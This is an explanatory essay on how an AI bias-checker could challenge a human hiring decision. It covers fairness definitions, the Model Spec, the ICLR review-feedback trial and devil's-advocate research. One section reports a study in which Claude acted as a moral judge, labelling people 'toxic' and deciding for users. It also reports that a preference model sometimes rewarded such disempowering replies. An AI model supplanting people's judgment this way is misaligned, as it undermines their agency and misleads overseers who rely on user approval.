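# How an AI bias-checker should challenge a human decision-maker

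## What a bias-checker does and how it can respond

A bias-checker is an AI assistant that looks for unfairness in a person's decisions and tells the person when it finds some. The person may be choosing whom to hire, marking essays or approving loans. The person still makes the decision and is responsible for it, whereas AI screening tools recommend or reject applicants for an employer. Those tools can also be unfair. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* reports racial disparities in the recommendations of one vendor's product. When a bias-checker should speak up and how hard it should push are still open questions.

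For example, a hiring manager at a freight company might have 200 applications for a dozen analyst posts. The manager reads each file, gives it a score from 1 to 10 and types a short reason. Applicants who score 7 or more get an interview. The assistant sees the file, the score and the reason, and can look back at all the earlier files, scores and reasons. A flag is any notice from the assistant that a score may be unfair. An override is when the manager goes ahead anyway, which can be entirely appropriate because some flagged scores will be fair.

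Applicant 143 is a woman with good references, the right software experience and a two-year gap in her employment. The manager gives her a 5 and writes "gap in CV" as the reason. Whether that is unfair depends on facts missing from her file and on which of three meanings of "unfair" the employer has in mind.

### Three meanings of "unfair"

If men with similar records and gaps got 7s and 8s, the manager is treating like cases differently because of the applicant's sex. American lawyers call this disparate treatment, and an applicant can sue over it under Title VII, the employment part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act. The National Law Review describes it as intentional, though indirect evidence, including data, can prove it.

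Unequal treatment can favour the group expected to suffer from it, so a checker built to look only for bias against women would miss bias in their favour. In *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied an Asian lending platform whose staff approved or refused small loans, averaging about $450, by hand. For a time the platform approved every applicant, so the researchers could see how borrowers whom the staff would have refused repaid their loans. Their statistical model separated preference bias, where the evaluator simply favours one group, from belief bias, where the evaluator expects one group to repay better. Both biases favoured women. The belief bias faded as evaluators saw how particular borrowers repaid, but the preference bias persisted.

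The manager might instead take two points off every applicant with a gap of more than a year, men and women alike. Among 100 men and 100 women, 40 in each group might have scored 7 or 8 without the deduction, with nobody higher. If 12 of those women and 4 of those men have long gaps, 28 women and 36 men get interviews. The same rule applies to everyone, but women lose three times as many interviews because of it. This is disparate impact in American law. The British term is indirect discrimination, which Acas, the public body that advises on employment disputes, defines as a rule that is the same for everyone but has a worse effect on people who share a protected characteristic such as sex or race.

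Demographic parity requires that the chance of a favourable decision not depend on group membership. The manager's shortlist fails this standard because it includes 28% of one group and 36% of the other. It also just fails the looser "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which flags a position when one group's rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Here the ratio is about 78%. *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria* (Morse, Teodorescu and Bart, 2024) cites a count of more than twenty other statistical criteria that researchers have proposed, and some of these conflict.

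However, *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) notes that a disparity in hiring outcomes is not enough to show that anyone discriminated, and that the motives behind human decisions are hard to uncover. The manager's rule might be defensible if long gaps predicted worse work in this job. The law is also in dispute. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised in June that the EEOC's reading of disparate impact under Title VII is unconstitutional. Employers still face liability for disparate impact under Title VII and under state and local laws, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026), though federal enforcement may change. An American employer therefore has to decide whether its checker should flag a rule that is applied equally but affects groups differently, since the checker cannot determine that from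 the data.

In a third version, the manager has no rule about gaps. On Monday morning, the manager gave an 8 to Applicant 61, also a woman, with the same gap and nearly the same record. The manager reviewed Applicant 143 late on Thursday. Group membership doesn't explain the difference in their scores. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call this kind of error noise in their book *Noise*. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Daniel Kahneman defines bias as the average error across many judgments and noise as the variability of those errors. Olivier Sibony adds in the same interview that only about a quarter of a typical performance rating reflects performance, and the rest is noise. That figure is for ratings of existing employees and may not apply to scores based on a paper file, but it suggests that a checker would find plenty of inconsistency in the manager's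 scores.

Plain inconsistency does not amount to disparate treatment or disparate impact, but the book *Noise* still counts it as unfair. Whether errors look like noise or bias also depends on whose decisions the observer sees. *Noise* points out that if half of a company's managers are biased against women and half are biased in their favour, the company has no overall bias but a lot of noise and many hiring errors. An assistant watching one of those managers would see unequal treatment that an auditor looking at the whole company's averages could miss.

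The distinction matters because each kind of unfairness calls for a different correction:

- If the manager marks women down for gaps and not men, applicant 143's score should go up.
- If the manager docks everyone with a gap, raising her score alone would be unfair to the fifteen other people who lost an interview the same way. The flag belongs on the rule.
- If the manager is merely inconsistent, the assistant can tell that the 5 and the 8 do not fit together, but not which of them is wrong. Perhaps applicant 61 should have had a 5.

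The assistant also needs to know the applicants' sex to find either of the first two problems, but applicants seem to like algorithms that ignore such details. Morse and colleagues asked 575 full-time workers in the United States to imagine applying for a job at a company that used a hiring algorithm. Those who read that the algorithm ignored demographic details rated it fairer than those who read nothing about fairness. Those who read that it met demographic parity or a third criterion, equal opportunity, did not. Leaving out demographic details often fails in practice, because other facts in the file, such as an employment gap, carry the same information. Applicants would more readily accept a checker that didn't know their sex, but it could detect little beyond inconsistency.

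### Six responses, from silence to a hard stop

When something about the 5 looks wrong, the assistant can respond in several ways, which the table lists in order of force.

| Response | What happens to applicant 143's score | Cost to the manager | Cost to the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | The 5 stands. | None | If the score is unfair, she loses the interview and never learns why. |
| Question | The assistant asks how the gap bears on the job. | A moment's thought | The manager can brush the question aside. |
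| Objection | The assistant states that the score looks wrong and gives the reason. | A few minutes, and some irritation | A mistaken objection may talk the manager out of a correct score, hers or a rival's. |
| Request for written reasons | The manager has to justify the 5 in writing. | Perhaps ten minutes, and a record that others may read | The manager may produce a better excuse instead of a better score. |
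| Referral to a second reviewer | A colleague scores the file as well. | Some loss of control, plus the colleague's time | Delay, and a second reader with biases of their own |
| Hard stop | The 5 cannot take effect until someone else releases it. | Loss of authority over a decision the manager still answers for | A fair decision may sit in a queue, and other applicants may wait with it. |

After asking a question or raising an objection, the assistant can still defer, that is, let the manager's score stand. Referral is a form of escalation because it passes the concern to someone other than the decision-maker. A hard stop usually involves escalation too, because somebody has to lift the block.

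Small delays add up over 200 files. At five minutes per file, the manager needs a little under 17 hours for the whole job. If the assistant flags 40 scores, asking a one-minute question about each adds 40 minutes, while requesting written reasons that take ten minutes each adds almost seven hours, or 40% more work. The manager spends this extra time whether or not a flag is right, but applicants benefit only from correct flags. Even a correct flag hurts some applicants, such as one who loses an interview because an overgenerous 8 is corrected.

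Courts in China already use the more forceful responses in systems that check judges for inconsistency. The Diplomat (2019) described an "abnormal judgment warning" that some courts were trying out, mainly for criminal sentences. When a judgment differed significantly from those in similar cases, the system automatically alerted the judge's superiors, who could then start supervising the judge. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) describes alerts that appear while a judgment is still in draft. A judge who wants to depart from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines must first justify the departure to the court's leadership. This requirement combines a request for reasons, an escalation and something close to a hard stop.

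Luo thinks this creates a presumption against independent reasoning and harms people with unusual cases, because judges fit those cases to a template. The evidence is fieldwork and documents, with no count of how many sentences became fairer or less fair. It also comes from a system whose political leadership already wanted less judicial discretion, and a freight company has no such aim. But any checker that measures only distance from past decisions would share one weakness. If the manager had marked down women with gaps in the first 142 files, the checker would flag an 8 for applicant 143 but not a 5.

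Even in a friendlier setting, a forceful challenge can do harm beyond the time it takes. *Noise*, which argues for more consistent judgment, concedes that poorly managed procedures can make decisions bureaucratic and demoralise professionals who feel they are losing their autonomy. It also accepts that the best achievable level of noise may be above zero once the downsides of removing it are considered.

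### The decision observer

Human bias-checkers were proposed before AI ones. In 2011, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony drew up twelve questions for executives to ask about a team's recommendation, such as whether the team had explored alternatives and whether self-interest had influenced its view. Ten years later, *Noise* built on the list by proposing a decision observer, someone who watches a group as it works towards a judgment and uses a checklist to spot signs of bias as they appear.

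Most other remedies for bias assume a particular bias in a known direction. For example, a boss who expects teams to be optimistic might add a month to every project plan. But if a team's leader is already too cautious after a late project last year, the extra month makes the error worse. When the direction of error is unknown, a bias-checker has to look for several biases at once. The decision-maker should not fill this role, because people recognise biases in others more easily than in themselves.

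The book's sample checklist follows the course of a meeting. Its questions include whether the group swapped a hard question for an easier one, whether dissenters expressed their views, and whether a number of doubtful relevance played an important part. Nearly all of them concern errors of reasoning. Prejudice comes up once, next to a question about whether anyone was already committed to a conclusion, so the word may only mean making up one's mind early. A checklist for the hiring manager would need its own questions, such as whether a man with the same gap would have lost two points.

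Three kinds of people could fill the role, each with a drawback. A supervisor can watch how a team works as well as what it proposes, but has many other duties. A team member who acts as "bias buster" may quickly run out of political capital. An outside facilitator is neutral, but costs money and lacks inside knowledge. An AI assistant is most like the facilitator, with the same gap in knowledge but a much lower price. It may not have been told, for example, that the analysts need a licence that lapses after a year away from work. That requirement would make the manager right to override a flag on applicant 143.

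*Noise* treats observation as a remedy for bias, which an observer can often see, and recommends other procedures against noise, which nobody can see in a single case. An assistant has one clear advantage over a human observer: it can compare file 143 with file 61 in a second, so it may detect some noise as well as bias.

The book says that decision-makers themselves must start the process and support it, and it strongly advises against appointing oneself as observer. Workplace software will often break this condition, as when an employer imposes a checker on a reluctant manager. Even for willing decision-makers, the evidence was limited. The book reports encouraging results from informal, small-scale efforts, but its authors knew of no systematic study.

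Software versions have followed. *ABI Approach* (2024) proposes an automated observer that detects one bias, a preference for risk, and counts it as an advantage that a program does not share a human observer's cognitive biases. That is true, but a program can have biases from other sources, as the racial disparities in AI hiring tools show. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* adds that critics dispute even the more modest claim that algorithms eliminate noise.

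*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a proper test. In the study, 414 people in 138 groups of three chatted online to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty post. Each member held some facts that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. In two of the three conditions, a language model followed the chat. After each message, it rated from 0 to 100 how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or argue for an alternative. It intervened only when the highest rating passed 70. It was not told which candidate was best.

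Groups agreed on the right candidate 32.6% of the time without the model and 56.5% of the time with it, whether it wrote to members privately or to the whole group. So a model that mostly keeps quiet and has no access to the answer can improve a hiring decision. However, the task was not about fairness, and it was designed to have a correct answer, which applicant 143's score does not have. The experiment also had no condition in which the model spoke at random or on a fixed schedule, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the model's choice of when to speak.

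### Four views of the job

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about how the assistant should respond to the hiring manager. On one view, it should state its objection once, with the reason, and then let the manager's score stand. On another, it should argue against every score, like a devil's advocate, so that the manager always has to answer the opposing case. On a third, it needs the power to call in a second reviewer or block the score, because an objection the manager can ignore protects nobody. On a fourth, it should leave individual scores alone and show the manager the pattern in their past scores.

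## The case for advising once and then deferring

On the first view, the assistant might tell the hiring manager, "This 5 looks too low. The only reason given is the gap, and applicants 22 and 87, both men with gaps as long, got a 7 and an 8." The manager either changes the score or leaves it, then opens the next file. The assistant does not raise it again, tell anyone else or delay the score.

The assistant should object only once to each decision. If the manager marks down another woman for a gap, in file 171, the assistant can object to that score too. But repeating its objection about applicant 143 would pressure the manager without offering new evidence, and a manager who gives in at the third reminder may do so only to stop the reminders. The one objection must be clear, because a vague remark about "consistency" would leave the manager guessing what the problem is.

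The best argument for deferring after advising once is that the manager often knows things that are not in the file. Perhaps a referee said on the phone that applicant 143 had missed deadlines, and the manager typed "gap in CV" because it was quicker. The assistant sees only the poor reason and cannot tell whether the manager has a better one.

Suppose the assistant flags 40 scores as unfair and is right about 24 of them. A manager who had to accept every flag would correct those 24 scores but spoil the 16 fair ones. A manager who can override flags might accept 18 of the correct ones and 4 of the false alarms, leaving 6 unfair scores standing and spoiling 4 fair ones, which makes 10 mistakes instead of 16. This manager overrides 18 flags, 12 of them appropriately. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and more than half of the overrides are appropriate, deferring to the manager is better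 than making the manager accept every flag.

A manager who overrode flags at random would fail that test, because most of the flags are correct. The argument also gets weaker as the checker gets better. If 36 of the 40 flags were correct, the manager could make at most 4 appropriate overrides, and 5 bad ones would make deference the worse policy. So the case for deferring depends on how well people tell good advice from bad, which experiments can measure.

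The manager also answers for the result. They will supervise the new analysts and explain the shortlist to a director and, if an applicant sues, to the employer's lawyers. If the assistant could force a 7, the manager would have to defend a choice they did not make.

Policing may also change how the manager works. Someone who expects a machine to catch unfair scores has less reason to look for them, and the easiest way to avoid flags is to give scores that don't trigger them. A manager could stop the flags by giving everyone with a gap a 7, without considering whether gaps matter for the job. Luo described something similar in Chinese courts, where judges fitted unusual cases to a template. This part of the case is plausible but has less evidence behind it than the rest.

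### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, comes close to this view. The February 2025 version already allowed the assistant to "politely push back" when a request conflicted with established principles or the user's own interests. At the time, OpenAI wrote that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

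The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 29 October 2026, is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

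The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that matters most for a bias-checker, which warns against two opposite failures. A model that follows instructions only literally, or aims for immediate approval, is least useful in the cases that people did not foresee. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. In the passage's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. Mowshowitz's blunter summary is that the AI should warn people when they are being idiots and then let them be idiots.

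In the hiring case, the assistant could tell the manager about applicants 22 and 87 and suggest reconsidering the 5 in light of them. It would not be entitled to change the 5 to a 7 itself just because it expected the manager to agree eventually.

The Spec also has norms against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. It should approach questions objectively by default, though users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a particular side. Newsroom America explains that the model should not infer such a request from a guess about what would please them. A bias-checker should therefore not soften its thirteenth flag because the manager was visibly annoyed by the twelfth.

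However, under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), deference to the manager is a default that an employer can change. The Spec gives the most authority to fixed rules, followed by OpenAI's other instructions, those of the developer who builds a product on the model, and those of the user. If the freight company sets up the checker, the company is the developer and the manager is the user. The company could tell the checker to send every unresolved objection to the personnel department, and that instruction would outrank the manager's wish to be left alone.

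The Spec is also a statement of aims, which OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully meet. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. The angry email example is fairly easy because the person who decides is also the one who may regret the decision.

### When an AI supplies the value judgment

Some evidence from real conversations supports the worry about an AI putting its judgment in place of a person's. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Using a tool that protects users' privacy, they rated conversations for their potential to disempower the user in three ways:

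- The conversation could leave the user with false beliefs about reality.
- The user could hand a moral judgment over to the assistant.
- The user could outsource a decision or action that ought to express the user's own values, for example by sending a personal message that the assistant wrote.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations. Problems were concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health. In the conversations most relevant to a bias-checker, Claude acted as a moral judge. It labelled people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about them, without helping the user work out their own values. Some users who sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

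Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also got more approval than average. These conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not say why. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering one. An employer therefore can't rely on managers' satisfaction to tell whether a checker has taken over the managers' judgment.

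The study supports the case for deference only in part. It mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers could seldom see what users did afterwards. In the cases about moral judgment, users had handed the judgment to the AI, whereas a bias-checker volunteers its opinion. The study also defines disempowerment by the user's own values, so a manager who knowingly prefers men and scores them accordingly would not count as disempowered.

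The study is more useful as a guide to wording. Learning that two men with the same gap scored higher makes the manager's beliefs more accurate, but how heavily a gap should count against anyone is partly a value judgment. Sharma and colleagues think people have to discover their values for themselves, so even a well-meaning AI can disempower them by supplying its own. An assistant following this advice would report the comparison and let the manager decide how much the gap should count. But that reasoning suits private life better than hiring, because a freight company can have a policy on employment gaps, and the manager's job is to apply it regardless of personal values.

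### A field test on peer reviewers

The best field test of optional, private feedback comes from scientific peer review. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, received 11,603 papers for its 2025 meeting and assigned about four reviewers to each. Like the hiring manager, reviewers gave scores from 1 to 10 and wrote down their reasons. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's comments would lead reviewers to improve their reviews.

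Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly split the papers into three equal groups. The system would give feedback on none of the reviews in the first group, half of those in the second, and all of those in the third. After a reviewer submitted a review chosen for feedback, the system waited an hour so that the reviewer could fix typos and make other small edits, and then posted its comments.

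Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see the comments, and they were not used to decide whether to accept a paper. Reviewers knew a language model had written the comments and were free to ignore them. The system commented once and did not respond to anything the reviewer did next, which is very close to advising once and deferring.

The researchers built the system as a chain of five Claude Sonnet 3.5 models, each with different instructions. Two read the paper and the review and separately drafted feedback. A third merged the drafts. A fourth checked that the comments were accurate and clear, and removed superficial or nitpicking ones to avoid overwhelming or annoying reviewers. The fifth paired each remaining comment with the passage it addressed.

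The feedback then had to pass four automated tests, which checked that it was constructive, addressed the reviewer, did more than restate the review and had the right format. If it failed, the system ran the whole chain again, and after a second failure it posted nothing. Each review took about a minute to process and cost about 50 cents.

Of the 22,467 reviews chosen for feedback, 18,946 received it, usually three or four comments each. Another 2,692 were good enough to need none, and the system withheld feedback on the other 829 because the feedback had failed the tests.

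Not counting trivial edits, reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the 22,364 reviews in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the system's effect because it leaves out the reviews that the system skipped, most of which were already good. But even if nobody edited any of those, reviewers would have updated 22.4% of all the reviews chosen for feedback, still 13 percentage points more than in the control group.

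The changes seem to have been improvements, since machine-learning researchers judging blind found the revised reviews clearer and more informative than the originals. Reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions, and those who updated their reviews after feedback added about 80 words on average. Reviewers chosen for feedback also had longer discussions with the papers' authors later, and those who received it were more likely to change their scores after those discussions.

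So people act on private comments they are free to ignore. Keeping the comments private may not make them much less helpful, since the model's messages in the group hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues helped as much in private as in front of the whole group. But reviewers left nearly three-quarters of the ICLR reviews that received feedback unchanged, and the update rate doesn't show how often they were right to do so.

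The ICLR system also had an easier subject than a bias-checker would. It looked for vague criticisms, misunderstandings that the paper could clear up, and unprofessional remarks, but not for bias against any group. The researchers did not show it the reviewers' scores, so it could not have objected to one. Asking a reviewer to explain "not novel" is a mild request, while telling a manager that women with gaps are scoring lower than men sounds like an accusation. Managers might dismiss that more often than reviewers dismissed the ICLR comments, or they might take it more seriously.

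### The applicant did not agree to this

The main objection to deferring is that an unfair score harms applicant 143, who has no say in the decision. She never agreed that the manager should have the last word, and she will probably never learn that the assistant objected. Respect for autonomy is most convincing as a reason to defer when people are deciding about their own lives. Here the manager is deciding about hers, and loses little by ignoring a good objection.

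The Model Spec takes some account of people in her position. According to Newsroom America's summary, care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, and minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. But an assistant can attend to her circumstances and object on her behalf, and still leave her with a 5.

Researchers who submitted the ICLR papers could read and answer their reviews, and some reviewers changed their scores afterwards. But an applicant for an analyst job usually sees neither the score nor the reason for it, so only the assistant is likely to challenge the manager's mistake.

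A defender of deference can reply that the applicant did not agree to let the assistant judge her either. Somebody must make the final decision, and applicants as a group do best if that is whoever is right more often about the disputed scores. In the example with 40 flags, deferring to the human led to 10 mistakes and obeying the assistant led to 16, and the mistakes harmed applicants either way. If a person made the decision, the applicant can at least demand an explanation from that person.

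This reply holds only while most of the manager's overrides are appropriate. It is weakest when the manager is prejudiced, because such a manager can use the private knowledge that justifies deference as an excuse. One unexplained 5 may well reflect a phone call to a referee. If the manager overrides nine objections about women with gaps and accepts every objection about men, phone calls are an unlikely explanation. An assistant that treats each decision separately would still defer all nine times.

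Keeping a record of each objection and the manager's response would help somewhat. The ICLR trial had a version of this, since the programme chairs could see the comments. The manager would still decide applicant 143's score, but someone else at the company could later notice the nine overrides. By then the interviews might be over, so the record would help the next round of applicants more than it would help her. A manager who knows that someone will read the record may also feel policed, which advising once and then deferring is meant to avoid.

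## The case for always arguing the other side

From 1587 the Catholic Church had an official, the promoter of the faith, who argued against each candidate for sainthood. People came to call him the devil's advocate because the candidate's defender was called God's advocate (Varol, 2018). He might argue that all of a candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth, in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), writes that the Church did not want to learn after canonizing someone that the person had behaved badly. Because every candidate faced the same opposition, the official could argue against one without implying that he thought ill of them.

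A bias-checker could do the same job for the hiring manager. It would argue against all 200 scores, whether or not it found anything wrong with them. For example, it would make the best case for interviewing applicant 143, whom the manager gave a 5, and for turning down applicant 61, who got an 8.

Always arguing the other side would make the assistant's objections much less likely to offend. An assistant that objects to only a few scores implies that those scores are suspect. If it argues against every score, no single argument is an accusation, and the manager can consider each one on its merits.

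An assistant that argues against every score also doesn't need to be good at spotting unfairness, because it can't let an unfair score go unchallenged. One that chooses when to object will miss some unfair scores, including the worst ones if it shares the manager's prejudices. Always disagreeing leaves less room for sycophancy too, since the model never has to decide whether to risk annoying the manager.

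A manager who knows they will have to answer the best case against their score on every file may start looking for that case before typing the score. They would soon stop giving "gap in CV" as a stock reason if the assistant asked every time what the gap had to do with the job.

### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

Management researchers have tested two structured ways of arguing the other side. Macmillan's textbook page *Resist Groupthink* defines devil's advocacy as arguing to raise concerns about an idea. Dialectical inquiry adds a rival solution.

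Devil's advocacy on applicant 143 would go roughly like this:

1. The manager gives her a 5 and states the reason, along with the assumption behind it, which is that two years away from work makes an analyst's skills rusty.
2. The assistant attacks the reason and the assumption without suggesting another score. It might point out that her references are good and that nothing in the file shows her software skills have lapsed.
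3. The manager answers the criticism or changes the score.
4. The assistant criticises the new answer, and the two continue until the manager has a score and a reason that stand up.

In dialectical inquiry, the assistant would instead build a complete rival assessment from the same file. It would start from the opposite assumption, that a gap reveals nothing about skill, and might arrive at an 8. The manager would then compare the two assessments, decide which assumptions to keep and work out a score from them. This takes more work, but it gives the manager an alternative as well as a list of faults.

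In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared both methods with consensus, in which group members talk until they agree. Groups using either method made better recommendations, based on better assumptions, but the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their decisions. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, attributed the gains to better use of each member's abilities. Groups using either method made significantly better recommendations than their members did on average.

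Other experiments compared the two methods with the "expert approach". *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes this as the traditional practice of basing strategy on analyses and proposals from staff experts, and notes that earlier research on the two methods had produced conflicting results. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments found that devil's advocacy did better than the expert approach, with weaker support for dialectical inquiry. But in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a management simulation, and dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positions than devil's advocacy or consensus. Participants were also most satisfied with dialectical inquiry, contrary to earlier experiments.

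It is still unclear which method is better, but there is reasonable evidence that organised opposition can improve a business plan. The people in these experiments were mostly working on one large problem that was worth arguing about at length, whereas the hiring manager has 200 small ones and about five minutes for each.

### Assigned and authentic dissent

None of those comparisons tested whether an appointed opponent helps as much as a person who really disagrees. Nemeth and her colleagues did so in two experiments published in 2001.

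In one experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight ranges, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. The researchers controlled all the messages, so each participant saw prewritten arguments that seemed to come from the other three. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third also agreed in some groups and argued for a high award in others.

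Some participants understood that the dissenter believed in the high award, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. Both groups heard the same arguments, word for word. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers sorted the thoughts by whether they were the participant's own and which side they favoured.

People who had faced authentic dissent generally had the most thoughts of their own, balanced between the two sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the position they already held. Devil's advocacy is supposed to make people consider the drawbacks of their preferred option, but here it seems to have had the opposite effect.

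Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether the problem was that nobody knew the devil's advocate's real opinion. Groups of four discussed a management problem over eight rounds, while an accomplice of the researchers typed dissenting comments from a script. The accomplice appeared to be either an ordinary dissenter or a devil's advocate whose own opinion was unknown, known to oppose her argument, or known to match it. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could.

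Only the ordinary dissenter led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. The three versions of the devil's advocate made no significant difference to the number or quality of solutions. This was true even of the advocate who believed what she was saying, although the group knew she believed it and she used the same words as the ordinary dissenter. The only difference was that someone had asked her to say them.

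These experiments measured thoughts and ideas rather than correct decisions, and a longer list of solutions would not necessarily make anyone's scores fairer. But a study that measured a different outcome points the same way. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed on an option at the start and others were split, and some used a devil's advocate while others did not. The study measured whether groups sought mainly information that supported the option they already preferred. Real disagreement prevented this bias better than devil's advocacy did. Confidence seems to explain part of the difference, which makes sense because a person who is less sure of an answer has more reason to look for evidence against it.

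Genuine disagreement also helps in hiring. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hiring case with four options. Each member held only some of the facts, as in the faculty-hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues. Initial disagreement improved the groups' decisions. In *Group Processes in Intelligence Analysis*, Hastie (2011) cites this experiment among others as evidence that prior differences of opinion help most problem-solving groups.

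The 1980s experiments and Nemeth's conflict less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons. The earlier researchers compared appointed opposition with consensus or with a single expert plan, and judged the resulting business recommendations. Nemeth compared appointed opponents with people who sincerely disagreed. An appointed opponent may therefore be better than nothing for a big strategic choice and still be a poor substitute for a real dissenter.

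### Why staged opposition may entrench the first view

One explanation is lack of effort. *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a management book published in Business Standard, points out that a devil's advocate has little to gain from challenging the dominant view zealously, so many do it half-heartedly. If that were the whole problem, an AI would largely solve it, because a model doesn't risk falling out with colleagues and can argue as hard against the 200th file as against the first.

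Nemeth's dissenters all used the same script, so the difference in her results must come from how people listened rather than from half-hearted arguments. Nemeth suggests that a role-player shows no courage or conviction, and that people respond differently to someone who is acting. They cannot persuade an actor to change position, so there is no real argument to win or lose. A listener can treat each objection as an exercise, think of a reply and move on, and after a few rounds may feel that the original view has passed a test.

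By file 30, the hiring manager could easily have learned that the assistant argues for a higher score whenever the score is below 7, and have a standard answer ready. The written reasons might get longer while the scores stayed the same.

Repetition is a separate problem, even when the objections are sincere. Chief Learning Officer's *Cultivating Constructive Devil's Advocates* warns that a person who always takes the contrary side becomes a "broken record" whom others stop listening to. Its example is Henry Wallich, a governor of the US Federal Reserve in the 1970s, who complained that his repeated dissents over inflation had lost their effect, though he meant every one. An assistant that objected 200 times would have the same problem and would also be insincere, and alert fatigue would probably set in early.

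Nemeth does think one exercise comes close to authentic dissent. In an interview with Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes Finchwood Capital, an investment firm that requires a written case against each stock after deciding to buy it. The memo takes several days to write and has to stand up to questioning. She thinks this works because people who seriously try to show that they are wrong begin to see the drawbacks for themselves. If she is right, the decision-maker most needs to write the contrary case, and an assistant that writes it for them may remove the benefit.

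### AI devil's advocates

Researchers have tried giving the role of devil's advocate to language models, partly because people find it unpleasant. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, built an early version with GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now long out of date. They recruited 350 people to work in 120 small groups, and each group predicted whether each of eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. A separate AI program gave the group a recommendation on every case.

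The researchers had deliberately trained that program on skewed data, leaving out Black defendants with relatively few prior crimes. It was right in 66% of cases overall but in only 48% of cases involving those defendants. The researchers wanted to know whether a devil's advocate would help the groups use the biased program's advice more sensibly.

The devil's advocate had four designs. It opposed either the program's recommendation or the group's initial majority view, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion whenever someone argued for the side it opposed. Only the design that argued against the program throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate. The gain was small, about 0.14 standard deviations, and only just passed the usual significance test.

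This is weak support for a bias-checker that always opposes the manager. The successful version opposed a machine, whereas the versions that opposed people's own majority view had no significant effect on accuracy. The gain also came mainly from defendants like those in the program's training data. The bias affected Black defendants, whom the program had not learned about, and in their cases the devil's advocate tended somewhat to reduce reliance on wrong recommendations, but not reliably.

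The groups that became more accurate rated their own performance lowest, even though their results had improved. They also rated their teammates' information as less precise and less useful than groups with no devil's advocate did. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made the discussion uncomfortable. Some participants also stopped listening when the devil's advocate repeated itself, and one suggested leaving it to itself.

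Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, studied groups with unequal power, which are more like most workplaces. They formed 12 groups in South Korea, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior deserved a bonus, and the instructions steered the junior towards a different choice from theirs. Each group discussed a promotion and a choice of contractor in an online chat. In one of the two discussions, GPT-4o posted a polite counterargument after about every eight messages.

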